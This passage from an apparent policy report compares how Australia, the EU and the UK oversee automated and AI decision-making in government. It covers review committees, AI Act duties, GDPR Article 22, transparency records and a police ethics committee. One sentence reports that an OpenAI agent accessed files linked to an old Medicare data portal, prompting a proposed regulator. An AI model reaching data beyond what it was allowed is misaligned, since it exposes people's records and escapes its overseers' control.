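Robodebt might never have reached this committee. Its central step was division by 26, which is not one of the four types of AI listed in the policy's registers: generative AI, machine learning, natural language processing and computer vision. The committee also reviews new uses, so an established system such as the aged care tool would not qualify, even if it counted as AI. A legal framework for all automated decisions would suit both cases much better.

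The committee also might not learn of a legal warning. The assessment tool includes a question about whether an agency has obtained legal advice, but under the guidance the agency should summarise only the subject of the advice and leave out its content, because disclosing it could waive legal privilege. An agency could therefore record that it had taken advice on "social security law" without revealing that the advice was unfavourable. Protecting privilege is a legitimate concern, but outsiders who don't ask further could miss the kind of warning that officials left out of the Robodebt proposal.

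### After an incident

Under the November 2025 plan, the committee would support responses to incidents, advise on remedies and make sure that later proposals took account of the lessons. The June announcement involves the committee only after the agency has completed its own response and repairs. Until then, a governance body or senior executive within the agency oversees the work.

If the benefits department finds that its system has wrongly refused 300 claims, it needs to stop the refusals and pay people quickly, without having to prepare committee papers first. A later review can compare the department's account with incidents elsewhere and pass on the lessons, as the Digital Transformation Agency's *About the AI Review Committee* describes.

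But the agency first has to accept that it has had an incident. Centrelink's officials treated averaging as normal operation for years, while recipients, lawyers and journalists told them it was wrong. A committee that waited for the agency to finish responding would have had nothing to review during those years. By the time the committee gives its advice, the agency may already have decided who was harmed and what to pay them, and those are the decisions in which affected people might most want an outsider involved.

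### Public servants or outside experts

The government decided early that the committee's members would come from the public service. When the finance minister's office confirmed this in 2025, iTnews' *Government minds to dominate federal AI oversight committee* contrasted the choice with an independent review of the public service led by David Thodey, a former head of the telecommunications company Telstra. The review had urged the service to "look out, not in" and to recruit more people with outside experience. In early 2026 the DTA was still hiring someone to set up and run the committee, as iTnews' *DTA seeks federal AI oversight committee lead* reported, and it named the members only in June:

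| Member | Position |
|---|---|
| Chris Fechner (chair) | Chief executive, Digital Transformation Agency |
| Kate Conroy | General manager, AI Safety Institute |
| Carly Kind | Privacy Commissioner |
| Michelle McGuinness | National Cyber Security Coordinator |
| Jo Talbot | Acting deputy commissioner, Australian Public Service Commission |
| Andrew Watson | Deputy commissioner and chief data officer, Australian Taxation Office |

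Senior officials know how agencies work, can see confidential material more easily and may find it easier to get colleagues to listen. The Privacy Commissioner also brings a regulator's experience. But all six work for the government whose systems they review, and the chair runs the agency that wrote the AI policy and helps other agencies adopt AI. If the tax office referred a system, one member would be reviewing his own employer's work. In NSW, the chair and most members come from outside the state government. The federal committee has no representative of benefit recipients, and no outside academic or community lawyer who could criticise an agency without worrying about working with it again.

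The committee was due to hold its first meeting in late June. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Appendix A*, the timetable for the public service AI plan, schedules one or two trial reviews for late 2026. By early 2027 the committee should be reviewing all high-risk cases, meeting every six weeks and giving agencies written advice. That may be too slow for an agency that wants to launch a system next month.

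The DTA promised to publish the committee's terms of reference and a communiqué after each meeting, but did not promise to publish its advice. There is no sign so far of a completed review, any published advice or a change in membership, although the first reviews were not due until late 2026. Nobody outside government can yet judge whether agencies follow the committee's advice.

### Agency accountability or mandatory rules

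Lucy Poole, the DTA's deputy chief executive, said the committee isn't meant to replace agency accountability or duplicate existing processes. Agencies remain responsible for identifying, assessing, managing and monitoring their own risks. The DTA also wants to balance scrutiny against faster adoption. If the committee could approve or block the benefits system, the department might treat approval as proof that the system was safe and check it less carefully. Because the committee's advice is non-binding, the department still has to defend its decision.

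This argument works only if someone can make the department answer. Parliament's Joint Committee of Public Accounts and Audit, which examines government spending and administration, took evidence on that question in 2024. The *Policy and regulatory environment* chapter of its report describes the AI policy as largely self-regulated, with no enforcement mechanism. Researchers from a national centre on automated decision-making told the committee that no federal body had the power, or perhaps the will, to direct how agencies use AI. The DTA advises, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman can investigate but not give orders.

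The national auditor had seen a similar arrangement fail to produce reliable results when agencies assessed their own compliance with the government's protective security rules. It had warned that these assessments might suffer from "optimism bias", and wanted enough outside checking to keep agencies honest in their self-reporting, in a form that parliament could use. None of the 40 government entities that told the audit committee about their AI arrangements had commissioned an internal audit of its AI controls.

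The audit committee's recommendations went further than the evidence on advice and reporting. Parliament of Australia's *List of recommendations* calls for the government to convene a working group to consider legislation, mandatory rules across the public service, and who should enforce them. The mandatory rules would set clear thresholds for how far AI can take part in decisions. For the benefits department, a threshold might determine whether a caseworker must decide every refusal, however the department rates its own risk. The audit committee also recommended a statutory parliamentary committee on AI. The government would need that committee's approval for any rules on public-sector use, though agencies would still run their systems.

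The December 2025 policy answered part of this criticism by making registers and impact assessments compulsory. It did not give anyone power to overrule an agency's risk rating or order a system to stop, so a benefits department that rated its own residual risk as medium could still keep the review committee out. The government has been more willing to propose binding oversight for AI companies than for its own agencies. iTnews' *Gov proposes AI safety regulator* reports that in November 2026, after an OpenAI agent had accessed files linked to an old Medicare data portal, ministers proposed a regulator that could impose significant penalties on companies developing the most advanced AI. The companies would have to allow independent evaluation of their models, however safe they thought them, and disclose incidents quickly. Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) reports that a separate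 parliamentary inquiry then recommended a standing parliamentary committee on AI, though its recommendations don't change the law.

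## The European Union: duties in law, enforced by outside regulators

In the European Union (EU), outside regulators can order a public body to correct an AI system or stop using it, which the Australian committees cannot do. This power comes from the AI Act, a 2024 regulation that applies directly in all 27 member states and covers both companies and public bodies. However, most of its rules on human oversight will not apply until December 2027, because lawmakers postponed them in July 2026. Until then, a public body's main duty to involve a person comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in 2018.

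### How the AI Act divides the work

The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system, from the deployer, which uses it. The benefits department would be the deployer of a flagging system it bought, and both provider and deployer of one it built. The main oversight duties apply only to high-risk systems. An annex lists the high-risk areas, which include deciding whether people qualify for essential public benefits.

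If the department bought its flagging system, the work would divide as follows:

1. The provider designs the system so that people can oversee it (Article 14).
2. The department assigns competent people to oversee it (Article 26).
3. Before first use, the department assesses the effects on fundamental rights and notifies the regulator of the results (Article 27).
4. The regulator, which the Act calls a market surveillance authority, can inspect the system and order corrections.

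*Article 14*, in the European Commission's official online text, requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to understand its limits, interpret its output and stay aware of automation bias. They must also be able to disregard or reverse a result and stop the system safely. A screen that showed the caseworker only the word "refuse" would probably fail these requirements, because the caseworker could not tell what the flag meant. The provider can build oversight measures into the system or specify them for the department to carry out, so a software company may shape the caseworker's role before the department has considered it.

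The department must follow the provider's instructions and choose overseers who have the "necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support", according to the European Commission's *Article 26*. This comes close to defining meaningful involvement, but it doesn't mention time, which may or may not count as support. The department is also still free to organise its own staff, so if the instructions call for a person to review each flag, the department decides whether that person reviews 20 flags a day or 200.

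Once the system is running, Article 26 also requires the department to monitor it, tell claimants that it uses a high-risk system in decisions about them, and keep the system's logs for at least six months. If the department has reason to think the system endangers people's health, safety or rights, it must suspend the system and inform the provider and the regulator. As with the US duty to stop, this depends on the department itself noticing the problem.

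The rights assessment covers how the department will use the system, whom it is likely to affect, how it could harm them, how people will oversee it and how claimants can complain. The European Commission's *Article 27* lets a deployer rely on an earlier assessment in similar cases, including one by the provider. This saves work, but a provider's assessment is unlikely to contain much about how many caseworkers the department has.

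The regulators can examine a provider's documents, demand corrections and impose penalties, as the European Commission's *Market surveillance authorities under AI Act* explains. When an authority finds a breach, it gives the provider or deployer a deadline to fix it. If they don't fix it adequately, the authority can restrict or prohibit the system.

### No approval before an ordinary launch

No authority has to approve the level of human involvement in advance for an ordinary high-risk system such as this one. The provider assesses its own design. Outside assessment bodies have a role in only one of the listed areas, biometrics, according to a recital in the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The department must send the results of its rights assessment to the regulator but doesn't have to wait for a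 reply.

The Act also doesn't require a caseworker to decide every refusal. Article 14 requires oversight "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". The department could argue that a supervisor with a stop button is enough, and the regulator could later disagree and order a change. Canada's directive, by contrast, requires a human decision at Levels III and IV.

EU providers also have some discretion over classification. A provider can conclude that a system in a listed area is not high-risk, for example because it only performs a preparatory task. The provider must document its reasoning, which national authorities can ask to see, and register the system in an EU database. The Omnibus kept the registration duty but shortened the entry. The exemption does not cover systems that profile people, and a system that looks for suspicious patterns in claimants' records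 almost certainly does. The benefits department would therefore find it harder to use this exemption than a US agency would to use the "principal basis" test.

### Where the law fixes the human role

The Act is much more specific about remote biometric identification, which means identifying people at a distance, for instance by comparing faces in camera footage with a database. An incorrect match can lead to an innocent person's arrest. Three rules apply to different uses:

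| Use | Human check | Main exception |
|---|---|---|
| Any high-risk remote biometric identification | At least two competent people separately confirm the match before the deployer acts on it | Police, migration, border and asylum uses, where EU or national law considers the rule disproportionate |
| Live identification by police in public places | A court or independent authority authorises each use beforehand | In an emergency, police can start first and request authorisation within 24 hours |
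| Search of recorded material for a particular suspect or convicted person | A court or administrative authority authorises the use; police must ask beforehand or within 48 hours | First identification of a potential suspect from objective facts linked to the offence |

The two-person rule is the clearest case in which the EU legislature, rather than the provider or deployer, sets the level of human involvement, but its exception covers the public bodies most likely to use the technology. The exception depends on a law, so a police force can't exempt itself, but a national parliament could exempt all of its country's police forces at once.

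Even where the rule applies, the two people can come from the same body, and one of them can be the system's operator, according to a recital in the Act reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. How much the second check adds depends on whether the second person compares the faces afresh or mostly trusts the first person's answer.

The court or authority that authorises a search decides whether the police may run it, but not how carefully an officer must check the match. The permitted purposes for live identification include preventing a terrorist attack and finding suspects in serious crimes, according to the text reproduced by Mishcon de Reya. The country must also have a law that allows such use. If the police start searching recorded material before they request authorisation, and the authority then refuses, the police must stop at once and delete the personal data linked to that search.

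Under the rule on recorded searches, the police may not take a decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone based solely on the system's output. They must also document each use and send the regulators annual reports that leave out sensitive operational data.

Authorisation is the strongest form of advance review in the Act, because the outside body can refuse a search and the police must comply. It is practical because the authoriser reviews one search in one investigation. A benefits system may process 10,000 claims a year, too many for a judge to review individually.

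### Who supervises a public body

A public body's regulator depends on what it does, as the European Commission's *Article 74* and the Omnibus set out:

| Public body or system | Regulator |
|---|---|
| Benefits department, and most other national and local bodies | The market surveillance authority that the member state names |
| Listed high-risk systems for law enforcement, migration, border control, justice and elections | The data protection authority, or another body with the same guarantees of independence |
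| EU institutions and agencies | The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), except for the EU's Court of Justice when it acts as a court |
| Most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose AI model | For the company's duties, the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission |

Under the arrangement in the last row, two regulators can each supervise part of a single caseworker's role. Suppose the benefits department buys a claims assistant from a company that also developed the underlying model. The AI Office would check whether the design lets a person oversee the assistant, and the national authority would check whether the department had assigned someone able to do so. If the caseworker kept missing errors, each regulator might reasonably suspect that the cause was something the other was responsible for checking.

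Regulators can obtain full access to a provider's documentation and data sets. They can see source code only if they need it to assess the system and other methods have failed or proved insufficient. This access helps them investigate a faulty model, but the code doesn't show whether a caseworker opened the payroll records before refusing a claim. To find that out, the regulator needs the department's logs, its staffing figures and probably a visit.

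The Omnibus also clarified that bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality regulators, can request documents through the market surveillance authority, which must obtain them from the provider or deployer where necessary. An equality body that suspected that the flags disadvantaged migrants could use this route, but it would have no power under the AI Act to order the department to stop.

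Each member state decides whether and how much its regulators can fine public authorities. One country could fine its benefits department for failing to assign competent overseers, while another only issued orders. For EU institutions, the AI Act lets the European Data Protection Supervisor impose fines of up to €1.5 million for prohibited uses and €750,000 for other breaches.

The Netherlands already fines public bodies under data protection law. In 2021 its Data Protection Authority fined the tax administration €2.75 million for unlawfully processing the nationality of people who applied for childcare benefits, including in a system that rated the risk of their applications. A fine on a public body is paid with public money, so an order to change the system may do more for claimants.

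### The timetable after the 2026 Omnibus

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Omnibus postponed them partly because technical standards were late, and partly because member states had been slow to set up their regulators. The resulting dates appear in the regulation and in the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*:

| Date | What applies |
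|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | First prohibitions, including the limits on live biometric identification by police; AI literacy duty |
| 2 August 2025 | Deadline for member states to name their authorities and adopt penalty rules |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency rules; enforcement of the prohibitions and the literacy duty |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for listed areas such as benefits, policing and migration, including Articles 14, 26 and 27 |
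| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Final deadline for public authorities' older high-risk systems |

The rule on police use of live biometric identification is the only biometric rule that already applies. The two-person check and the authorisation requirement for searches of recorded footage will apply from December 2027, with the rest of Articles 14 and 26.

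The literacy duty already applies, but the Omnibus weakened it. Providers and deployers must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but they don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. A one-hour course might satisfy this duty even if it didn't make caseworkers any better at spotting when a system has flagged a case wrongly.

The 2030 date gives departments a reason to launch early. If the benefits department starts using its system in November 2027, it has until August 2030 to comply, unless the system's design changes significantly. If it waits until January 2028, it must comply from the first day. By launching early, the department could refuse claims until August 2030 without meeting the AI Act's oversight duties, though the GDPR would still apply.

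### The rule already in force: Article 22

Article 22 of the GDPR sets a default that the AI Act lacks. It covers decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. According to Levitina's legal article *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* (2024), it is written as an individual right but works as a general prohibition with exceptions. Refusing a benefit clearly has such an effect, so the department may not refuse benefits automatically unless an exception applies. Police investigations fall under a separate directive with a similar rule.

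The exceptions are a contract that makes the automated decision necessary, the person's explicit consent, and EU or national law that authorises it. A benefits department would normally need such a law, since a claimant who depends on the money can hardly consent freely. Levitina reads the article as giving people a right to human review afterwards wherever automation is permitted. The text expressly grants that right for contract and consent, while a law that authorises automation must include its own suitable safeguards. National parliaments can therefore, within limits, allow automated decisions that a caseworker reviews only on appeal. The United Kingdom inherited Article 22 when it left the EU and has since replaced it.

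A department could try to use the word "solely" to avoid the rule by adding an official who approves everything. European data protection authorities anticipated this in guidelines that Levitina summarises. Under the guidelines, a decision still falls under Article 22 if the official lacks the authority or competence to change it, or looks only at the system's output.

The EU's Court of Justice tightened the rule in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave it a low score for her. SCHUFA argued that it had only produced a number and that the bank had made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it in deciding on the loan. Otherwise the woman could have lost the rule's protection, because the bank didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score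 and SCHUFA would not have been responsible for the refusal.

The ruling matters to public bodies because the court considered how much weight the score carried in practice. If caseworkers almost always refuse the claims a system flags, a claimant could argue that the flag is the decision. The case involved a private lender and a score from another company, so courts still have to decide how far the ruling applies when a department uses its own system.

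A court or regulator could not tell from the share of flags that caseworkers accept whether anyone is checking them, since a high share can also mean that the system is accurate. In the earlier example, the system flags 10,000 claims and 500 of the flags are wrong. Perfect caseworkers would accept 95% of the flags, and caseworkers who caught only three in five of the errors would accept 97%. The court or regulator would have to look at what the caseworkers did with each claim.

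The European Commission has proposed changes to the GDPR, including to Article 22, in the same package as the AI Omnibus. The changes were still under negotiation when the Omnibus took effect, according to the law firm White & Case's briefing *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

### What regulators mean by meaningful

The Dutch Data Protection Authority published guidance on Article 22 in July 2025 for organisations in every sector. Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*, a summary by a service that tracks technology rules, describes four parts:

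- People: reviewers consider all relevant factors, including ones the algorithm did not use, and know enough about AI to question it.
- Technology: the interface presents data in context and doesn't push reviewers towards the system's answer.
- Process: reviewers see the case at the right time, have a manageable workload and can really override the result.
- Governance: the organisation writes down its policy, trains its reviewers and monitors measures such as the override rate.

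This guidance is more useful to a caseworker than Article 26 of the AI Act because it makes workload part of the test. A department that expected 200 reviews a day would have trouble showing that its process met the third point. Courts can disagree with the authority's interpretation of the law, but departments still have reason to follow the guidance because the authority may later investigate them.

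In 2026 the EDPS turned similar ideas into specific practices for EU institutions in its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*. Under the checklist, reviewers' job descriptions should state that they can override the system. Reviewers should also be able to halt the whole system without fear of reprisal, and should have a maximum workload per shift. More than one person should independently check decisions with legal effects, with a procedure for settling disagreements.

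The checklist also suggests ways to test how well reviewers perform. An institution can test how they decide without the system's help, plant false cases to see whether they notice, and examine a sample of past decisions. If the benefits department re-examined 10% of its 10,000 flagged claims, the sample would contain about 50 wrong flags. If caseworkers had caught three in five, they would have missed about 20. Auditors could find those 20 by checking the payroll records and see what the caseworkers had overlooked.

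The EDPS describes the checklist as a self-assessment tool, not a test of legal compliance. It also says that if a system needs frequent human intervention to avoid harm, the institution should fix it before using it. If a caseworker reverses a quarter of all flags, the department should question its decision to buy the system, even though the caseworker may be doing excellent work.

### SyRI and the limits of a human check

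The Dutch government used a system called SyRI to look for welfare fraud. It combined records from bodies such as the tax administration, benefits agencies and municipalities, and compared them with a model of what fraud looked like. SyRI did not stop anyone's benefits. Analysts at a government inspectorate examined the possible matches and produced risk reports. Officials at the participating agencies then decided whether to investigate.

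On paper, people were involved at two stages after SyRI flagged someone. But the government kept the model and its risk indicators secret, and did not automatically tell people that they were the subject of a report. So flagged people could not show that the flag was wrong, and outsiders could not tell whether the analysts were correcting the model's mistakes or confirming them.

Civil rights groups, a trade union federation and two well-known writers took the state to court. In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life under the European Convention on Human Rights. The court found that the law was not transparent or verifiable enough. It accepted that a risk report could significantly affect a person before an official made any decision, but it left open whether SyRI fell under Article 22. The government did not appeal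 and stopped using the system.

The court ruled against SyRI because safeguards were missing. Levitina attributes the system's end to discrimination by income and ethnicity, which the court treated as a risk but could not check for because it had not seen the model. The court did not find that the analysts were careless. Its ruling supports the narrower point that a government can't rely on officials' checks as a safeguard if no outsider can find out how the system reached its results.

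Unlike an advisory committee, the court could end the scheme. It had no stake in SyRI's success and did not need the ministry's consent. But by Levitina's count the system had been operating for six years, and the case reached the court only because organisations with money and lawyers brought it.

### Legal force after the fact

The European Commission says market surveillance authorities should be "independent, impartial and unbiased". If one of them finds that the benefits department's caseworkers can't do their job, it can act without the department's agreement. The department's managers know this before they launch the system, so they may hire another caseworker even if no inspector ever comes.

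That effect will be weaker if inspections are rare. Member states have been slow to set up their authorities. An authority that supervises both private companies and public bodies will also need people who understand benefits law, and nobody yet knows how many each country will employ. The Commission expects complaints from individuals to be essential to enforcement, but a claimant who knows that the department uses a high-risk system still won't know how long the caseworker spent on the claim.

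When the regulator investigates, much of its evidence will come from the department, which writes the rights assessment, reports its own incidents and holds the logs. If a claimant complains after eight months and the department has kept logs for only the required minimum of six months, the record of the decision may be gone. Levitina argues that the law should require human reviewers to be assessed continuously, because poor oversight can leave people worse off. Experiments on human reviewers help to explain this concern. Neither the GDPR nor the AI Act expressly requires the department to measure how many wrong flags its caseworkers catch.

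Regulators have one chance to act early, when departments notify them of the results of their rights assessments. An authority that read these notices as they arrived could spot a department planning 200 reviews per caseworker per day and question it before many claimants had lost money. However, the Act sets no deadline for reading the notices.

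## The United Kingdom: departments decide, with published records and local advice

United Kingdom (UK) government departments can let an AI system take part in decisions about people without a central body's approval. They choose the level of human involvement within the limits of data protection law, and must publish a record of their more important tools. In the spring of 2026, neither data protection law nor the government's transparency standard required central approval, and the UK had no equivalent of the EU's AI Act. In the West Midlands, a committee advises the police on their AI projects and publishes its minutes.

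Some central control could still come through spending. The Public Accounts Committee, which examines government spending for parliament, had made recommendations on the use of AI in government. In May 2026 the senior official at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology told the committee that most of the work on these recommendations would finish in autumn 2026 or later, instead of early 2026, according to a summary of the committee's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary* (2026). The unfinished work includes oversight of funding and rules for buying AI.

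### From a ban to safeguards

The UK inherited the EU's general ban on solely automated decisions with serious effects. In early 2026, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR, which still carries its EU title, *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016). The four articles work as follows:

- Article 22A contains the test. A decision is solely automated if "there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". It is significant if it has a legal or similarly significant effect on the person. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person.
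- Article 22B restricts solely automated decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. They need either the person's explicit consent or a substantial public interest. In the second case, the decision must also be necessary for a contract, or a law must require or authorise it.
- Article 22C sets the safeguards for other significant automated decisions as well as these. The organisation must inform people about the decision and let them comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest the result.
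- Article 22D lets ministers adjust the test and the safeguards by regulation.

If the benefits department refused a claim automatically after comparing it with payroll records, it would have to provide the Article 22C safeguards, but a caseworker would need to look at the claim only if the claimant asked. A disability claim would be harder to automate because it involves health records. Section 2 of the Social Security Act 1998, which lets a computer make benefit decisions, might supply the legal authority, but the department would also have to show a substantial public interest.

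The change may matter more to agencies without such a statute. Under the old rule, they usually needed a law authorising the automated decision. They now have more freedom under data protection law, but they may still lack the power in public law to let software decide.

The Article 22C safeguards apply only when no person is meaningfully involved in the decision. If the benefits department has a caseworker approve each refusal and considers this check meaningful, it will conclude that it doesn't owe claimants the safeguards. If the caseworker accepts every flag after a glance, the department is wrong, and claimants may not know that they could have asked for a person to intervene.

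The police have a parallel set of rules, which took full effect on 5 February 2026. The Data Protection Act's provisions on *Automated individual decision-making* (2018) use the same test of meaningful involvement, but a decision counts as significant only if it adversely affects the person.

Ministers have considerable power over what counts as meaningful human involvement. Under Article 22D, the Secretary of State can make regulations declaring that a particular kind of case does or does not involve it. A regulation could provide that a caseworker who sees only the system's flag is not meaningfully involved, which would make the safeguards apply across government. It could also provide that a trained officer's signature is enough, which would let departments avoid the safeguards with a token check. Both houses of parliament must approve such regulations. Ministers can also add safeguards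 or declare that a particular measure is inadequate, but they can't use these powers to amend Article 22C.

### The regulator's draft guidance

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, issued draft guidance on the new articles, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (ICO, 2026), on 31 March 2026. The consultation closed on 29 May, and the guidance was still a draft in June. The ICO intends to use it to develop a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions.

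Under the draft, a person is meaningfully involved only if they have real authority, understand the basis of the system's output and can challenge or override it, according to the law firm Stevens & Bolton's *The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* (2026). The draft also gives "decision" a broad meaning, as the law firm Wiggin notes in *Automated decision-making*. This may make it harder for a department to argue that its system produces only flags, not decisions.

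The ICO has evidence that organisations misjudge their own human checks. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance* reports that many employers told the ICO their automated recruitment tools only supported human decisions, when in practice the tools were often making the decisions without meaningful human involvement. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) also refers to evidence that organisations apply the idea of meaningful involvement inconsistently.

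### A public record for each tool

The Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard is a template that public bodies use to describe their algorithmic tools. The government introduced it in November 2021, after the 2020 dispute over exam grades, and later made it compulsory for central government. It covers tools that significantly influence public decisions or deal directly with the public. According to a minister's answer republished in Parallel Parliament's *Public Sector* (2025), all departments must publish records, as must arm's-length bodies (public bodies that work at some distance from ministers) that provide public services or deal with the public. The government recommends the standard to other public authorities but doesn't require them to use it.

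According to Parallel Parliament, another minister told parliament in November 2025 that each record must describe the decision-making process, human oversight, technical specifications and risk assessments. Departments can withhold some commercially sensitive information. A claimant could learn from a record for the benefits department's system that a caseworker reviews each flag before the department refuses the claim. The minister's list doesn't include how long caseworkers spend on a claim or how often they overrule the system, so the record might describe the caseworker's intended role accurately but reveal little about what happens in practice.

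Departments were slow to publish. *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025), a post on the official Data in government blog, counted 59 records in May 2025, 53 of them published in the previous 12 months. Only about six had therefore been published a year earlier, two and a half years after the standard was introduced. By April 2026 the total was 125, according to *Designing transparency for government AI*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site. Ministers have given parliament less consistent figures, putting the total at over 70 in July 2025 and "over 36" that November.

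The article also reports that the government met its target of publishing records by the end of 2025 for all tools that departments had identified by March 2025. The target excluded departments' arm's-length bodies and any tool that a department hadn't recognised as needing a record, so outsiders can't use it to work out how many records are missing.

Even so, ministers rely on the standard for an overview of AI use across government. When an MP asked in early 2026 whether the science department kept a register of AI systems, the minister pointed to the public collection of these records, *Algorithmic transparency records* (Parallel Parliament, *Government Departments*, 2026). The Government Digital Service, which runs the standard, studied in March 2026 how well the records improve public understanding and trust, according to its *Working in the open*. Such a study wouldn't show whether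 publishing a record leads a department to give its caseworkers more time or authority.

### An ethics committee for one police force

The standard is not compulsory for local police forces. Since 2019, West Midlands Police, which covers Birmingham and the surrounding area, has had a different form of openness through a Data Ethics Committee set up to review the tools built by the force's Data Analytics Lab. The area's Police and Crime Commissioner, an elected official who oversees the force, created the committee.

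*Ethical review to support Responsible Artificial Intelligence (AI) in policing* (Oswald, Paterson-Young and colleagues, 2024) describes how the committee works. The commissioner's office appointed the chair, Marion Oswald, a professor at Northumbria University, and provides the secretariat. Members include academics in law, computer science and ethics, lay people and police representatives. The committee meets in private about every three months and publishes most of its papers and minutes, apart from sensitive material.

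The Lab and a police officer responsible for the project present each proposal to the committee. The committee can then advise approving it, approving it with minor or major amendments, or rejecting it, or it can ask for more information. For a project already in use, it can also advise the force to continue or change course. Its advice goes to the commissioner and the chief constable, who leads the force and decides operational matters. The committee has no budget or powers of its own.

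### One model, five years of minutes

The committee's longest-running case concerns a model that predicts which known offenders will go on to commit more harmful crimes. Offender managers, who supervise people with a criminal record, would use it to help decide who should receive support such as job training or addiction treatment.

The Lab presented the model at the committee's first formal meeting in April 2019. The West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner's *Ethics Committee 03042019 Minutes* (2019) show that members asked whether officers would have to use it, and how it would fit with their professional discretion. They also questioned using records of stop-and-searches that had found nothing illegal, because these might reflect police bias about whom to stop. The committee voted unanimously to ask for more information.

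In July, a chief inspector who led the force's offender management came to explain how officers might use the model. The force was managing about 6,000 offenders, but the model's data produced roughly 48,000. Each of the force's 314 offender managers would have had about 150 people to consider, compared with a usual caseload of no more than 20. The chief inspector said the force couldn't manage that many people and that many of them wouldn't need managing.

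Members worried that the model would eventually replace human decision-making. They wanted a study of how officers used it, as well as tests of its accuracy, to make sure officers didn't simply defer to it. The Lab's representative answered that it would keep checking the accuracy and look for feedback loops. Those checks could not show whether an officer had thought about the predictions. The chief inspector addressed the problem more directly by proposing a protocol for how officers should combine the output with their own judgement. The committee endorsed the protocol and again asked for more information, according to the West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner's *20190724 EC Minutes* (2019).

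The Lab rebuilt the model between July 2019 and January 2020 and removed the stop-and-search records in which officers had found nothing. The model excluded ethnicity, and the Lab also responded to the committee's concern that other data might stand in for it. A Lab or police interviewee told Oswald and colleagues that tests showed the remaining data could not identify anyone's ethnicity.

By November 2022, the force had evaluated a trial version. One problem was insufficient training, according to the West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner's *Ethics Committee Minutes and Advice 09.11.22* (2023). The Lab's internal evaluation, which Oswald and colleagues describe, suggested that offender managers made little use of the predictions, although these might help in borderline cases. The committee had feared the opposite, that officers would defer to the model.

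The evaluation also gave them reason to be cautious. Between September 2021 and April 2022, 92% of the model's predictions were correct, but only 38% of the people it predicted would commit high-harm crimes did so. Both figures are possible because such crimes are rare. The reported results would fit a group of 1,000 offenders in which about 54 went on to commit high-harm crimes, and the model correctly flagged about 41 of them and wrongly flagged about 66 others. The Lab cautioned that accuracy was hard to assess when so few people had moved to high-harm crime. An early rebuild in 2022 gave much better results.

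An officer who knew only the 92% figure might trust a flag that was more likely to be wrong than right. The published minutes record no comment from the committee on the fall in this measure. Oswald and colleagues think this may show how hard it is for members to interpret changes in a model's performance.

### The return of suspect data

At the same meeting in 2022, the force proposed adding data about suspects whom officers didn't have enough evidence to charge. Offender managers thought this would help them act earlier. The committee was uneasy about treating suspects like proven offenders and asked for a clearer proposal. It later requested a case study, which the West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner's *Ethics Committee minutes and advice 10.05.23* (2023) list as an outstanding action.

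The Lab returned in June 2024 with examples in which adding suspect data would have raised someone's harm score earlier. This score summarises a person's past crimes and appears beside the prediction. A member asked how often adding the data would have led to significantly earlier identification. According to the West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner's *Ethics Committee Minutes and Advice 12.06.2024* (2024), the presenter found this difficult to answer because each case took so much work to examine. The committee wanted assurance about when the tool might flag someone solely because of suspect data. Discussions were still under way when Oswald and colleagues reported that September.

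The force did change course on the stop-and-search records. The evidence that the committee influenced its use of suspect data is weaker. One committee member told the researchers that the committee's advice had limited the original model to people the police had charged. But the April 2019 minutes already describe a model of known offenders, and in July members were pleased that it excluded people who had only been suspects. The force seems to have made this choice before the committee gave any advice, and later tried to reverse it.

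### What the Oswald study found

Oswald and colleagues interviewed ten committee members, six people from the Lab and the police, and ten community representatives. They also analysed the committee's documents and observed two of the Lab's tools. They concluded that the committee influenced the design and use of the force's AI projects. Lab staff had begun to anticipate its concerns when planning new work, and one police interviewee couldn't remember ignoring any of its recommendations.

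The committee also helped to stop a project. A national policing team had built a model to predict who would commit serious violence with a gun or knife, and told the committee that the model's predictions were 54% accurate. The committee repeatedly objected that this was too low. The developers then found a coding error, and the true accuracy was much lower. They shelved the project partly because of the committee's objections. The Lab dropped another flawed project on its own initiative, and the committee praised it for doing so in July 2020, according to the West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner's *01072020 EC Minutes and Advice* (2020).

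One police interviewee thought the committee had too much influence, complaining that staff were holding back finished tools as if they needed its permission, when the decision belonged to the chief constable. If staff wait for the committee's approval, its advice can work like binding review even though the law hasn't changed. The same interviewee described not accepting some of the committee's conclusions because the wording was inaccurate.

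The committee often lacked the information it needed to judge how officers would use a tool. Data scientists usually presented the projects but didn't control what the police did with the results. In March 2024 the chair asked whether a senior officer would attend future meetings, according to the West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner's *Ethics Committee Minutes and Advice 27.03.2024* (2024). There was also no reliable process for bringing a tool back to the committee once it was in use, so members could approve a check by officers and never learn whether it worked.

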